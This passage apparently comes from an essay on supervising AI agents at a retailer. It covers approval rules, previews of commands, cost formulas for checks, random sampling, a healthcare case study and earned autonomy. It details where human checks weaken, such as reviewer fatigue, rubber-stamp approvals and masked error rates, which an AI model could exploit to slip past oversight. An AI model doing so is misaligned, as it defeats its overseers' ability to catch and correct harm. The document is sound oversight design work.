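- **Repair.** Workers can deal with breakdowns and help to improve the procedure. An agent could report that the refund script has no option for a discontinued product, and staff could then add one.
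- **Internal transparency.** Workers can see how the procedure works and why. The retailer could explain that agents check a customer's identity because fraudsters ask for address changes.
- **Global transparency.** Workers can see how their task fits into the whole. An agent that knows the warehouse ships at three o'clock can correct an address before then.
- **Flexibility.** Workers can depart from the procedure when it doesn't fit. An agent could pass the case to a person instead of forcing it into the script.

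Enabling rules may also improve people's commitment to their jobs. There is no good evidence that agents need this benefit, but they do need the information the rules provide. A strict rule can therefore still help an agent, as long as it is clear and leaves a permitted way to finish the task or hand it over.

A rule that only tells the software to ask a person may decide very little in advance. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions referred to them, and blocked only about 40% of out-of-scope actions overall. Yan recruited extra people for this group later, so the comparison with approving everything was not fully random. Still, people had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions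 that went ahead, so the "ask" rules had mostly postponed decisions, and people tended to say yes when asked.

### Checking steps, results or neither

In Ouchi's scheme, the choice between behaviour control and output control depends on whether the supervisor understands the steps and can measure the result. An overseer of AI agents should also ask whether anyone can undo an action, because that determines when to check it.

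| Task | Are the steps clear? | Is the result measurable? | Can staff undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a replacement kettle | Yes | Yes | Until it ships | Steps or result, before it ships |
| Replying to an angry customer | No | Yes, by whether the customer returns | Partly, with an apology | Results, from a sample |
| Correcting an address | Yes | Not until a parcel goes astray | Yes, until then | Steps, from the log |
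| Deleting old customer records | Yes | Yes, but only afterwards | Not without a backup | Before the agent acts |
| Advising which products to drop | No | Not for months | Until staff act on it | A person decides |

In the last case, Ouchi would have relied on careful selection and shared values. A firm can select and test its model, but its staff know less about the model's values than about those of a colleague they have worked with for years. It is therefore safer to let the agent propose and have staff decide, even where an economist such as Dessein would favour delegating the decision to a better-informed person.

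*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses reversibility and impact to screen actions in sequence. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. This keeps routine requests away from the reviewer if the software classifies actions correctly.

Output control usually comes too late for irreversible actions, but some results can be previewed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing temporary files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the whole program and its history. Anyone who sees only the command would approve both or refuse both.

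Wu and colleagues designed a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files it changes and what secrets it reads. A second model then approves or refuses the result. If it refuses, the system restores the copy and gives the agent a reason. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with this system, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six others. Wu and colleagues also designed a separate test that hides harmful behaviour inside ordinary tools. In that test, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with their system and at least 35.3% with the others. Their system wrongly blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks.

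A preview would help human reviewers as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems. In 80, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Before the retailer's agents delete old accounts, the approval request could read "This deletes 412 customers, 9 of whom have open orders." A firm can't do a trial run of a payment or an email to a customer in the same way, because it can't take either back once sent.

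### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself on average when

*pcL* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose that a reviewer costs $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. Checking a reply or refund takes one minute, and checking a deletion takes ten.

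| Action | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss | Average loss prevented | Cost of check | Check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 2% | 50% | $10 | $0.10 | $0.50 | No |
| $35 refund | 1% | 50% | $35 | $0.18 | $0.50 | No |
| $250 refund | 1% | 50% | $250 | $1.25 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Deletion of records | 0.5% | 80% | $20,000 | $80 | $5 | Yes |

If a mistaken refund loses the full amount, checking is worth its cost for refunds of $100 or more, which matches the limit the retailer set. That threshold depends on reviewers being attentive. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, checking is worth its cost only for refunds of about $370 or more.

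Wrong refusals also raise the cost of checking. If reviewers refuse 3% of good refunds, and each of these refusals costs $10 in delay and apologies, every check costs about 30 cents more and the threshold rises from $100 to about $160.

Checking many requests can also make a reviewer less likely to catch later errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of bad deletions when fresh and 5% after checking 50 other requests, the rates in Anthropic's experiment. Checking a deletion then prevents an average loss of $17 at the start of the session but only $5 after the 50 requests, which just covers the cost of the check. If those requests were $35 refunds, checking them cost $25, prevented less than $9 in losses, and made the reviewer less likely to catch a bad deletion, the most important error to catch. The retailer should send deletions to someone who isn't also approving small refunds.

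### Shared errors and rare disasters

The formula treats each error as a separate loss, which is wrong when all the copies can misread the refund rule on the same day. If that happens on one day in 100, and every refund that day is $50 too high, the average error rate is 1%. A check that catches half of the errors then prevents an average loss of 25 cents per refund checked but costs 50 cents, so under the formula nobody should check any refunds.

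But an employee can read five refunds in the first hour of each day for $2.50. If the five readings are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one reveals the error on the bad day. The staff can then correct the shared instructions and avoid the remaining $140,000 of that day's losses. Averaged over all days, this saves about $1,360 a day. A reviewer who misunderstands the rule in the same way as the agents could miss all five errors, so it helps to have different people read the refunds.

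The formula also fails for disasters so rare that nobody can estimate their probability. Suppose a bad command could erase the customer database and cost the retailer $5 million. If the chance is one in a million, a check that catches 80% of such commands prevents an average loss of $4, less than the $5 it costs. If the chance is one in 10,000, the same check prevents an average loss of $400. The retailer would need about three million independent runs without such a command to be reasonably sure that the chance is no higher than one in a million. An average also understates how bad a loss would be if it put the retailer out of business.

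For such actions, the overseer should reduce the possible loss instead of relying on a reviewer's attention. The retailer could keep tested backups, delay deletions by a week, or deny the agents permission to delete. Similarly, the checker in Claude Code's auto mode is built never to approve sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

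### What a random sample can find

Sampling lets an overseer find common faults without reading everything. If a fraction *f* of cases has a fault and the overseer reads *n* cases at random, the chance of seeing at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 2% of refunds are faulty, checking 150 at random will find at least one faulty refund about 95% of the time. That chance is nearly the same whether there are 3,000 refunds or 30,000. The retailer's employee, who reads 30 refunds an hour, would finish the 150 checks in five hours.

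The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78%, and they need about 300 checks to get back to 95%. If they notice only 13.6%, they need about 1,100. Small samples are also likely to miss faults that occur in one case in a thousand. Even a reviewer who recognises every fault has only a 14% chance of finding one in 150 checks.

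A random sample also provides the error rate that the review formula needs. Approvals of unusual cases can't provide it, because the refunds that agents refer to the supervisor when unsure will probably contain more errors than the rest. Software should choose the sample after the agents have finished, so that they can't recognise which cases will be checked and handle them differently.

The timing of checks matters because errors can come in bursts. If the retailer changes its instructions on Tuesday, 150 correct refunds from Monday don't show whether the new version works. A supervisor who checks thirty refunds an hour would find a mistake affecting every agent sooner than one who checks 150 every Friday.

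Sampling doesn't prevent harm in the cases it misses, so it can't replace checks before irreversible actions. If time is limited, the retailer should first review deletions and other actions that staff can't undo, then read a few refunds each hour to catch shared mistakes, and then approve refunds above the limit. Individual replies and small refunds need checking only when they come up in the sample.

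### A healthcare platform that agents built

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software who used agents to build a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and notes for a healthcare practice. She couldn't usefully read the code. One agent wrote it, and separate agents reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation.

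The operator kept control where an agent's work would last or affect real people, and delegated almost everything else. She approved the approach before an agent started work, tried each change in a private test version, and decided what went into the live system. She also approved any lesson that agents proposed adding to the rulebook they read at the start of each session. The agents had no access to live patient data.

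This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. The hidden parts caused more trouble. Some monitors recorded that a backup step had happened, but not whether anyone could restore the backup. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another monitor flagged a long job as broken and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

One report's pass rate included only checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks stop running and 78 of the other 80 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78% of all the checks passed. The operator learned to test her checks by deliberately recreating a fault and seeing whether the right alarm went off.

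Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform, and had no comparison to show whether her method reduced defects. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the builder, so they may have missed the same faults. The case is most useful as a warning that after a firm delegates checking, somebody still has to know what each check measures, whether it ran, and what a wrong result can trigger.

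### Letting agents earn more freedom

Several researchers propose giving agents more freedom after a period of good work, as managers often do with new employees. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a programming agent that adjusts how often it checks in with its user. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, the agent inferred that the user wanted fewer interruptions and stopped asking about low-risk plans. It still had to ask before touching security-sensitive files.

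Using approvals in this way is risky because a tired reviewer also approves nearly everything. The agent could gain more freedom just as its supervisor stops paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust. Dixon's proposal avoids this problem by basing an AI system's authority on validated results and reducing that authority when the evidence gets worse.

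Checked results can overstate an agent's reliability if they include the reviewer's corrections. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. Suppose an agent gets 67 of 100 cases right and a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors. Customers then receive about 90 correct answers, and a manager who looks only at those results may conclude that the agent no longer needs review. Without the reviewer, the success rate would fall to 67%. The retailer should therefore judge an agent by its answers before they are corrected.

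Azevedo also works out how much review a weak agent needs. If it is right in a share *r* of cases, reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, and the firm wants a share *q* of final results to be right, then it must review at least

(*q* − *r*) / ((1 − *r*)*c*)

of the work, assuming that it picks cases at random. For an agent that is right 55% of the time, a catch rate of 65% and a target of 80%, the answer is 85% of cases. Even reviewing everything would get only 84% of results right, so a firm that needs 90% has to find a better agent or better reviewers.

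Suppose the retailer wants to raise its agents' refund limit from $100 to $300. Under the review formula, if a one-minute check catches half of all errors, the retailer should stop checking $300 refunds only when the error rate is below about 0.33%. To be 95% confident of that, it needs to review about 900 independent refunds of the relevant size and find no errors, using reviewers who would catch nearly every error. At five minutes each, the reviews take 75 hours and cost $2,250. The higher limit would save at most about $80 a day in approvals, so recovering that cost would take at least 28 working days.

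A good record is weak evidence if the new work differs from the old. Nine hundred correct $35 refunds are little evidence that an agent will handle $300 ones correctly, since those may involve several items or attract more fraud. Nine hundred refunds handled by 200 copies of an agent on one quiet morning are also not 900 independent trials, because a later change in customers' questions could make all the copies fail at once. A long record also loses much of its value when the firm changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Unlike an employee who moves to a new desk, an agent may keep its name while running on a different model. After such a change, the retailer should return the refund limit to $100 until the new version has been through the same checks.
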